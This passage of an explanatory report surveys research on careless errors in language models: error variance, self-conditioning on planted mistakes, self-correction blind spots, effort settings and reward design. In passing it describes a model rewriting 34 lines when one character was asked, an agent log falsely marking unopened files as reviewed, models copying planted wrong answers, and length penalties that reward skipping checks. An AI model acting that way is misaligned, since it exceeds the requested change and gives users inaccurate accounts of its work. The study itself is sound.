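Averaging repeated attempts helps. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. In the worked example, averaging seven attempts would cut the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to 25%. Averaging works better for answers than for actions, because it can't restore a file that an agent has deleted.

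### Why scatter doesn't identify the cause

High variance between attempts does not show that a model was careless when it failed, even if it had solved the same task before. If a model slips at random in 10% of its work and never checks, the variance is the same whether the missing check is due to limited capability, training incentives or a speed–accuracy trade-off.

Missing knowledge also makes answers vary between attempts, as it did in DeepSeek-V3's birthday guesses. If a model picks a date at random, variance accounts for half of its squared error. The share is the same for a coding agent that passes a test in half of its runs, even though the agent, unlike the model guessing birthdays, can evidently do its task.

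One experiment shows that models can make erratic errors without a bad incentive. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, from 47 thousand to 5 million weights, to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The training examples were all correct, no grader scored the results, and nothing penalised length. As model size increased, bias still fell much faster than variance, as if the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. A capability limit is therefore enough to produce erratic errors, though the experiment doesn't show that it produces all of them.

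The shorter attempts were about as accurate as the longer ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that models err because they think too briefly.

However, Hägele and colleagues did not assign the lengths of the attempts, and a model may write more because an attempt has already gone wrong. They also chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that poorly specified rewards played no meaningful part in them, so their results leave the training-incentive explanation largely untested.

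### The largest trivial task a model never fails

Random sampling is one reason a model's answers vary between attempts. A tester can remove it by using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer each time. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) uses greedy decoding to define a zero-error horizon, the largest size *n* at which a model solves every problem of size *n* or smaller. The model fails at least one problem of size *n* + 1, which anyone can look up and try.

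Sato tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on four kinds of problem, including multiplication, parity and graph colouring. The size of a multiplication problem is the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. In parity problems, the model must decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In graph colouring, it must find the fewest colours needed so that connected points always have different colours.

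| Task | Zero-error horizon | A failure just beyond it | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | 4 characters | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Balanced parentheses | 10 characters | A string of 11 parentheses | Not balanced | Balanced |
| Graph colouring | 4 points | Five points with four connections | 2 colours | 3 colours |

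The parentheses case is the most embarrassing, since a string of odd length can't balance. These horizons rest on very different amounts of evidence. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 multiplications up to 126 × 126 right, but a parity horizon of 4 requires correct answers on only 30 strings. A single failure also determines the horizon. Missing one problem of size 10 would lower a model's horizon from 100 to 9, so a low horizon warns that a model can fail on small problems but doesn't measure how often it fails.

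The multiplication prompt told the model to answer with only the integer, so it couldn't show its working in the answer. Failing at mental arithmetic under that rule is a capability limit, or at most a speed–accuracy trade-off that the tester imposed. Errors by GPT-5.2-Thinking are harder to excuse because this version writes thinking tokens. When Sato tried it through the web interface in January 2026, it often said an unbalanced string was balanced, though its answers varied. Counting a dozen characters takes few tokens, so too little thinking would explain these errors about as well as a lack of ability.

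Changing the wording turned some failures into successes. Sato gave the older Qwen2.5 models the same multiplications in five phrasings, and the horizon of the 14-billion-weight model ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the phrasing. Errors that vanish when "×" replaces "\*" and the instruction changes slightly count as careless under the retest, even though no effort setting changed and no grader was involved. A retest under greedy decoding needs a change of wording because the model would otherwise repeat the same error and appear incapable of doing better.

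The kind of error changed with model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 2 to 1 × 1. The 32-billion-weight model answered 1,006 instead of 986 to 34 × 29, the sort of error that comes from a botched carry. Sato reads this as a shift from recalling memorised answers towards following a real procedure and making slips. In support, he finds that the smallest model's accuracy rises somewhat with how often the numbers appear in a large collection of web text (a correlation of 0.27), while in the largest model the link almost disappears (0.04). Even the correlation of 0.27 is weak, but the errors fit his account.

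### Long tasks made of easy steps

Slips in trivial steps matter most when a task has many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a long task in which the model can fail only at execution, because they supply the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is in a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they set the plan by naming one or more words, and the model adds the matching numbers to a running total. If *alarm* is 88 and *coach* is −31, the right reply to "alarm, coach" is 57. If *doubt* (−64) and *cable* (−32) come next, the right reply is −39.

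In the main experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without thinking tokens. All but the two smallest, which have 4 billion weights each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B lasted longest, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have left about 86% of runs without an error, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

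Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and they did worse still when they had to look up the numbers as well.

By the retest's standard, these errors are careless, because the model can do each operation but fails at the combination. But it's hard to see what the model would gain by cutting corners, since right and wrong replies are both a single number and there are no files to skip. Some errors even came from doing too much. Qwen3-8B sometimes broke the rule against showing its working by writing, for example, "39 + 51 = 90" in the answer field. These results are the best evidence in this group of experiments for a capability limit, and they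 place the weakness in keeping track, as the case of the 80 files suggested it might be.

Models do far better when they are allowed to write thinking tokens. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could total in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If slips were independent, these results would imply about one slip in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. Without any written working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, couldn't get beyond six words.

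However, the ranking mixes arithmetic ability with how much working a model normally writes. Adding up 2,000 numbers in writing takes many tokens, and a model trained with a length penalty may stop or skip ahead well before it reaches the limit of its ability. Gemini's 120 could reflect either limit.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy per turn might fall because the conversation gets long, or because the model's own errors accumulate in it. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors, starting from none, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

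Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with a perfectly correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models, with over 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

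The likely mechanism is that models learn in pretraining to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a transcript full of wrong totals is another wrong total. If an agent's log contains one entry that marks an unopened file as reviewed, the same tendency could make the next false entry more likely, and a single slip early in a job could lead to 69 skipped files. This extrapolates from sums to files, but some evidence is consistent with it. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs on three more realistic agent tests and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such judgments are subjective.

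Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' thinking didn't refer back to those answers, which suggests they worked out the total from scratch. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. RL may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the task right. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, which may weaken those turns' influence. Hiding old turns from a model without thinking helped too, but this is only possible when the task doesn't depend on them.

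Telling models to check their previous total worked much less well. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of context because the checks took so many tokens. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. In terms of the checking illustration, *d* was low and *c* was high.

Sums are an artificial task, and a model can always recompute them. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, using ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some conversations the user suggested a wrong answer. In others the history showed the model giving a wrong answer one or more times while the user repeated the question without objecting.

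On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of the three commercial models fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer and by 37% when the error was in the model's own earlier turns. On coding problems, the drops were 45% and 36%. Each model had failed these coding problems on its first try, so the results show how errors affect work at the edge of its ability, not work it normally gets right. In three smaller models, one earlier error reduced average accuracy across subjects by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five errors reduced it by 24% to 62%.

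When the models answered incorrectly, they mostly copied the planted error. After ten repetitions of a planted error on GPQA questions, between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers from seven small models matched the planted one. With four options, a model choosing at random among the wrong answers would pick the planted one a third of the time. Accuracy in a fresh conversation only weakly predicted accuracy after the planted errors.

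Copying also makes it harder to diagnose an error by asking again. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights normally varied its answers over 50 attempts at the same question, but after ten planted errors it gave the same answer every time. A tester who repeats a question in a conversation that already contains errors may therefore mistake variance for bias, and blame missing knowledge or a learned shortcut when a new conversation would have produced the right answer.

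The copying may come from the tendency to continue a text, as in the running totals. It may also come from training that rewarded agreement with users, or from a reasonable guess that a user who repeats a question without complaint accepts the earlier answer. Agreement with the user can't fully explain it. On controversial claims, models reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, but in only 18% when it came from the user.

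Nam and colleagues then trained three small models by RL on questions with planted errors in the context, and compared them with models that had the same training without the errors. Averaged over models and tasks, the models trained with planted errors had 43% higher accuracy when the context contained the model's own errors and 60% higher accuracy when it contained the user's. On school science questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B originally got 72% right. Ordinary RL on right answers lowered this to 14%, while RL with planted errors raised it to 92%. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, ordinary RL raised accuracy from 57% to 68%, and RL with planted errors raised it to 87%.

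So training strongly affects this weakness. But the new training may have taught a skill that the models lacked, so the result doesn't prove that a bad reward caused the weakness. The models got better at ignoring errors in the context, but not consistently better at correcting their own answers over successive attempts at a problem. Qwen3-4B's gains appeared on questions about people and social situations but not on logical reasoning.

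The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 make it unsafe to conclude from Qwen3 that thinking has solved the problem. Gemini lost accuracy even with up to 2,048 thinking tokens. Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026, is the newest model in any of these experiments and was the most prone to copying code. When it was shown a deliberately odd but correct program five times as its own earlier answer, it produced one identical program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems.

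### Errors in the model's own text

Besides copying errors, models can leave them uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model that misses an error in its own text could have caught it. The same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it left the error uncorrected despite having the knowledge to catch it.

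Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Tsui found that 14 open models without trained reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%, meaning that their accuracy fell by that proportion when the error to be corrected was their own rather than the user's. For example, a model with a blind spot of about 65% might reach the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but only 28% of the time when it is its own. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. Among commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

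Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training, so the models already had the ability to correct the error but were not using it. Part of the reason may be that a model can end its turn after a reply that sounds finished, such as "The answer is 3.", whereas it has to respond to a user's message. "Wait" makes the model continue, but it also hints that something is wrong, which may be part of why it works.

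Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train models to answer. In the ordinary collections he examined, the typical example contains no "Wait", "However" or similar sign of a change of mind. In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers tend to leave out their false starts, so their examples rarely show an error being corrected partway through a reply. When Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of errors being corrected, the blind spot shrank by 76%.

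In two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, he also recorded the internal activations at the end of the error and took the average difference between the two versions. Shifting the activations along that difference made the models correct more of their own errors. So the signal affects what the models write, but it isn't clear whether they respond to who wrote the error or only to where it appears, because authorship and position always changed together.

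No single explanation fits these results neatly. The models were able to correct the errors, so they didn't simply lack knowledge. The cause seems to be that they learned to imitate tidy examples in training, which doesn't require a grader to have rewarded careless answers. A speed–accuracy trade-off could also make a model stop after "3", although Tsui's evidence can be explained without one.

The planted errors probably exaggerate how much this matters in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they were certainly able to correct those. The other 90% or so might reflect missing knowledge or a failure to use it, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

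## Experiments that vary thinking time and stated stakes

Adding the word "Wait" made models correct errors they would otherwise have left, so allowing more thinking should remove at least some careless errors. This is easy to test by running the same model on the same questions at each effort setting. It is harder to find out whether models use their thinking where it helps, and whether they think more when a user tells them the answer matters.

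### What more effort buys

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at each effort setting. ARC Prize is an organisation that runs reasoning tests, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The last column below divides the extra cost of each step up in effort by the extra share of puzzles solved.

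| Test | Step in effort | Accuracy | Cost per puzzle | Cost of each additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Low to medium | 88.0% to 91.5% | $0.67 to $0.91 | $7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Medium to high | 91.5% to 92.0% | $0.91 to $1.04 | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | High to max | 92.0% to 92.5% | $1.04 to $2.33 | $258 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low to medium | 62.2% to 71.7% | $1.68 to $2.39 | $8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Medium to high | 71.7% to 72.1% | $2.39 to $2.74 | $85 |

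The average cost hides how steep this gets. At max effort, a right answer on ARC-AGI-1 costs about $2.50 on average, but each one that high effort would have missed costs about $258. (Half a percentage point is one puzzle in 200, so the larger figures are very rough.)

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, has a similar curve on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a blog post that uses the company's data, puts Sol at 51 points for $0.18 a task on low effort, 56 points for $0.29 on medium and 61 points for $0.95 on max. Moving from low to medium adds five points for 11 cents more a task, while moving from medium to max adds another five for 66 cents more. Artificial Analysis' own *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* gives the same score for max effort and the same cost for low effort.

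Higher effort settings cost more mostly because the model writes more tokens, since the price per token normally stays the same. Users also wait longer: according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*, the model takes 2.8 seconds to begin its answer on low effort and 22.9 seconds on max. On max, it wrote 128 million tokens to complete the Index, about twice the median for comparable models.

On ARC-AGI-2, raising Opus 4.8's thinking time from low to medium removed a quarter of its errors, which count as careless under the retest. The next increase removed hardly any of the remaining errors.

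Such curves show only the net change in accuracy. The curve rises by nine points whether medium effort fixes twelve answers in a hundred and spoils three, or fixes nine and spoils none. To count careless errors, a tester therefore has to compare the settings question by question, with several attempts at each question in each setting, because some answers would change between attempts even if the setting stayed the same.

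### When better notes do the work of effort

A third ARC Prize test, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, at six effort settings and in two harnesses, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that Astra can keep using them.

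| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra scored 98% on low effort in the other harness, so most of its failures in the Standard column seem to have come from losing track of its earlier work rather than from not trying. More effort made up for part of that loss, perhaps because a model that thinks harder about each move also writes better notes.

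OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* found much the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation roughly tripled its score with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a test set-up that makes its models look good, but ARC Prize ran the Astra comparison itself.

Two other results in the table are surprising. More effort often made the whole run cheaper, probably because a player who understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. A model that puts less effort into each step can therefore cost more overall. Astra also did twice as well with no thinking as with low effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, but it is a reason not to assume that each higher effort setting improves accuracy.

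Claude Opus 5 scored slightly worse at max, its highest effort setting, than at the setting below it on two coding benchmarks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports. Cheng-Yuan Lee, who develops the FrontierCode benchmark, offered an explanation. His benchmark penalises unnecessary changes, and Opus 5 tends to make more of them at higher effort. On one task it changed a single character at low effort, which was all the task needed, while at xhigh it also reworked 34 lines of surrounding code. The two benchmarks where the score dropped are not his, so this may not be the reason for the drop. Still, a user who asked for a small fix and got 34 rewritten lines could reasonably call the work careless, even though the model did too much.

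### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more thinking makes models less accurate. In the simplest, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, and that a friend's riddle gave a 61% probability that these were a Red Delicious and a navel orange. They then asked how many fruits it had. The answer to every such question is two, and the models were nearly always right when they thought little or not at all.

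The tests covered nine models: three from Anthropic's Claude family, three from OpenAI's o-series, two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1. As Claude Opus 4 received larger thinking budgets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the distraction was a snippet of Python code instead of a riddle, accuracy fell to around 80%. In its reasoning, the model considers the simple answer, then returns to the irrelevant details and tries to use them.

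Gema and colleagues also collected five answers to each question without setting their length, then ranked them from shortest to longest. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. As in the comparison by Hägele and colleagues, nobody assigned these lengths. The results for Opus 4 are better evidence because the testers varied the budget.

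Longer thinking also reduced accuracy in other ways. When asked to predict students' grades from their habits, Opus 4 at first relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few other students with their grades largely fixed this. In logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the longest attempts tended to be the least accurate. In these attempts, the models tested every possibility and doubted deductions they had already made. But when the testers set the thinking budgets for these puzzles, the results were mixed. As the budget grew, Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered.

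In one variation, Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resembled famous paradoxes but asked for something trivial. A question might mention the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then ask how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for recognising known problems. That would be a training incentive, but they didn't test the explanation by changing the training.

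These failures are far from universal. Accuracy held up with longer thinking on standard arithmetic tests, and o3 stayed fairly steady on the fruit questions when its budget rose. The tasks were built to expose the problem, so we can't tell from them how common it is in ordinary work, and all nine models are now old. But the results do show that a model can get a question wrong after thinking longer, even though it gets the same question right with less thinking. Such an error counts as careless under the retest, but haste can't have caused it.

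Failures to follow instructions are closer to what users complain about. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. On IFEval, which tests whether a reply obeys exact instructions, the reasoning model s1.1-32B scored 37%, while the chat model it was built from scored 77%. In one case another model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, interpreted the request correctly and planned a sensible answer, but then added "the" to a closing phrase that the user had specified exactly.

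On most of the tests, the replies that had got worse came after longer thinking than the replies that had improved, though there were exceptions, including both sizes of the OpenThinker model on IFEval. A more telling result is that replacing s1.1-32B's own thinking with a short summary of it raised the model's IFEval score by about 60%. The model may follow an instruction less reliably when a lot of its own reasoning comes after it, and a summary shortens that reasoning. However, GPT-4o wrote the summaries, so some of the improvement may be due to GPT-4o.

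Training can change whether longer reasoning helps a model. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models that got worse, or no better, as they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

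### Dropping a good line of thought

A model can also think for a long time without following any one approach through. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In their example, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 different approaches to one problem. The first would have worked, but the model left it after 411 tokens, wrote 7,270 more, and then guessed.

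Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer came after the model had already found a workable approach:

underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first workable approach) / (all tokens),

averaged over the wrong answers, and counted as zero where no approach would have worked. The example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, QwQ's average was 0.65 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37.

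Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one workable approach. That figure is probably too high, because the two other language models that judged the approaches accepted about 18% of the bad ones in a check on known cases. If errors were independent, judges like these would accept at least one of ten bad approaches 87% of the time.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention that made it harder for the model to change course. They lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of each approach, which cut the odds of writing such a word by a factor of about 20. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, with no further training. On the other tests, and in stronger models, the gains were between 0.6 and 2.7 points. So the model had been failing some problems it could solve, because it tended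 to move on too soon.

Underthinking doesn't save work, since wrong answers on the AIME problems were on average more than three times as long as right ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers. If these errors came from a speed–accuracy trade-off, they should come with shorter work. They look more like a weakness in deciding which line of reasoning to pursue, which could be a capability limit or a habit from training.

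In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, reported behavior that does look like giving up. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time. The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles got harder, up to a point. Then, as accuracy collapsed, it got shorter, although the models had plenty of their token budget left.

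Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the collapse. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 discs need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the 15-disc solution takes over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, where the player ferries a group across in a small boat, had no solution at all. A model is not being careless if it stops early on a puzzle that is impossible or whose answer exceeds its output limit.

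The reply doesn't fully account for the shrinking effort, since a list of 1,023 moves does fit in the output. The cause of the shrinkage is still unclear. The model may have judged the puzzle hopeless, or training may have taught it to stop once its reasoning no longer makes progress. Wang and colleagues mention another test in which reasoning models often wrote "I give up" partway through a word puzzle. Those words describe what the models did next, but they don't establish that the models had calculated that more work wouldn't help.

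### Promises, threats and "this is important"

If models control how careful they are, they should be more careful when they are told that more is at stake. Users have tried for years to make models more careful by offering tips, making threats or saying that the user's job depends on the answer.

A group at the Wharton School examined such advice in a series of reports. The first, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), showed that small changes in a prompt, or in how success is measured, can produce very different results from the same model. A later report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?* (2025), tested tips and threats on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. In most cases, neither made a significant difference on average. They could help or hurt on individual questions, and the researchers saw no way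 to predict which.

More recent studies of emotional prompts have found similar results. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues added a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The added sentence mostly changed accuracy very little, though results varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" had little more effect than "I am afraid". Human-written sentences led to the same conclusion as sentences from GPT-4o. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), the largest change in accuracy was 2.2%, from encouragement.

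Benchmarks full of hard questions mostly measure what a model knows, so they are poorly suited to detecting carelessness. Suppose a model gets 30% of a benchmark's questions wrong, and a tenth of those errors are careless. A threat that prevented half of the careless errors would raise accuracy by 1.5 points. In the comparison of human-written sentences, which used 219 medical questions, that would be about three questions. These results therefore don't show that models always do their best, or that they don't care.

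The prompts may also have failed to change effort, since a sentence about fear contains no information about the consequences of a mistake or what to check. Average accuracy alone can't show whether this happened. If accuracy stays the same and the model writes and checks no more than before, the experiment doesn't show whether extra care would have helped. If the model does write more and accuracy still doesn't change, then extra care doesn't help with those questions.

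A null result from varying the stated stakes is weak evidence against the idea that the model balances speed and accuracy according to the stakes of each request. It does not test whether training fixed that balance earlier or a developer set it.

Wording can have more effect when it describes how to work. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B prompts that stressed either caution or competence. The caution prompts led to longer hidden reasoning, more hedging and, at the high reasoning-effort setting, modestly better accuracy. The competence prompts led to shorter answers and more errors stated with confidence. The researchers interpreted this as a change in style rather than ability. The model may also have been following instructions.

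But instructions also have limits. When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea and not give up halfway, it changed course nearly as often as before, and its accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. The switching therefore seems more like a habit than a decision. Lowering the scores of words that signal a change of course cut their number by more than half and raised accuracy to 74.8%.

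### Whether models choose their speed

Models can learn to keep to a budget. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model called L1 to write the number of thinking tokens requested in the prompt, penalizing it more the further it strayed from that number. The user controls the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the model carries out that choice, as Claude Code did when Anthropic lowered its default effort.

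*Interoception*, a Stanford course project by Singh, gave Qwen3-4B number puzzles with time limits of 1 to 40 seconds and told it after each stretch of reasoning how much time remained. Before any training for the task, the model already spent longer on puzzles with longer limits (a correlation of 0.79), but it solved only 15% of the puzzles overall. RL that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy to 55%, but the correlation disappeared and the model gave no answer to 42% of the puzzles.

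Singh then added a bonus for finishing on time:

reward = *c* + λ · min(1, *T*/*t*),

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the time limit and *t* is the time taken. With λ = 0.15, the model got 50% right and ignored the clock. With λ = 0.30, it kept to time almost perfectly and got 17% right. No reward that Singh tried produced a model that did both well.

This is weak evidence, since it comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle, and the comparisons between settings mostly rest on single training runs. The prompt also told the model to answer when time was nearly up, so the early pacing may only reflect that instruction. If the result holds for larger models, it suggests that RL that rewards correct answers can unintentionally remove a model's ability to pace itself.

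To knowingly choose its speed, a model would have to do more than keep to a limit. It would have to adjust its thinking to how serious an error would be, without any instruction about length or care. It should also be able to list the checks it skipped and the risk of skipping them before anyone points out a mistake. If a tester altered the model's internal estimate of the stakes, the amount of checking should change too.

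No experiment, including these, has yet shown a model deciding that a mistake was worth the time saved. GPT-OSS-20B thought longer after a cautious prompt, but the prompt practically asked it to. Models write more on harder problems, but they could learn to do that without weighing costs, and they also write more when they are failing to solve the problem. Developers and users make the deliberate trade-offs on record when they pick an effort setting. On the evidence so far, a model that stops early is following a learned habit or an instruction.

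## Training experiments that reward right answers, brevity and abstention

If a model stops early out of habit, experiments that change the training reward may show where the habit came from. Outside researchers can run these experiments only on open models. Most of their experiments use small models and mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer.

### Rewarding only right answers

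The simplest reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The smaller model's accuracy on 500 new problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%.

To see where the gain came from, they sampled 256 answers to each problem before and after training. On training problems that the original model had solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, the success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points. On those it had solved in four attempts or fewer, the rate rose by at most 0.6 points. The pattern was the same on new problems. The original model had solved 78 of these in 65 to 128 attempts, and training raised the success rate above 50% on 65 of the 78. But the trained model failed all 256 attempts at a sixth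 of the problems that the original had solved one to four times.

Errors in the 65-to-128 group count as careless under the retest because another attempt often succeeds. Rewarding right answers therefore removes many careless errors on problems the model could already solve often. It helps little on other problems, and the model loses the ability to solve some of them.

This is how pass@1 can rise while pass@k stays level or falls. Kim and colleagues note that Yue and colleagues had already found this in various models for large enough *k*. For example, before training, a model might solve one of two test problems in 50% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Pass@1 would rise from 26% to 45%, but pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

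Kim and colleagues think the training method itself is responsible. The model attempts each problem several times, typically eight, and training makes it more likely to write answers like the right ones. If all eight attempts are wrong, the problem has no effect on the model. When the model solves a problem in only 4 of 256 attempts, a set of eight includes a right answer just 12% of the time, compared with 98% for a problem it solves in 96 of 256. Most changes to the model therefore come from easier problems, and those changes can make it worse at harder ones.

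RL seems to do more than make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Kim and colleagues also trained the original model on its own right answers, which raised its accuracy on new problems to 63.4%. Training it on right answers from the RL-trained model raised accuracy to 74.2%. If RL only made the original model's right answers more frequent, the two sets should have worked about equally well. The RL-trained model's answers must have been better in some way, but more visible checking doesn't seem to explain the gain, since they were not noticeably longer and didn't contain more words like "wait".

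The pass@k result also has an apparent exception. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained by RL beat the model it started from at every *k* up to 16 on two sets of competition problems. But 16 attempts are far fewer than 256, and the original model probably failed some problems because it ran out of tokens, since its answers to one set averaged 12,158 tokens under a limit of 16,384. Token limits can greatly affect accuracy. When Mohamadi and colleagues briefly trained a small model by RL on medical questions, its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 48.0% as its answers stopped running past the limit.

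Kim and colleagues started from base models, which have only been pretrained, so no RL grader had rewarded their careless errors. This supports the view that reliability is a part of skill that develops late. RL with an accurate grader can make models somewhat more reliable.

### When an unchecked answer scores more

Peng and colleagues give a standard version of the length penalty:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong,

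where length is the number of tokens and γ is a small number that the developer chooses. Wrong answers earn nothing however short they are.

In the earlier example, γ is 0.0001 and a 1,000-token check raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. If the answer itself takes 1,000 tokens, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without the check and 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768 with it. Even a check that caught every error would give an average reward of only 0.80.

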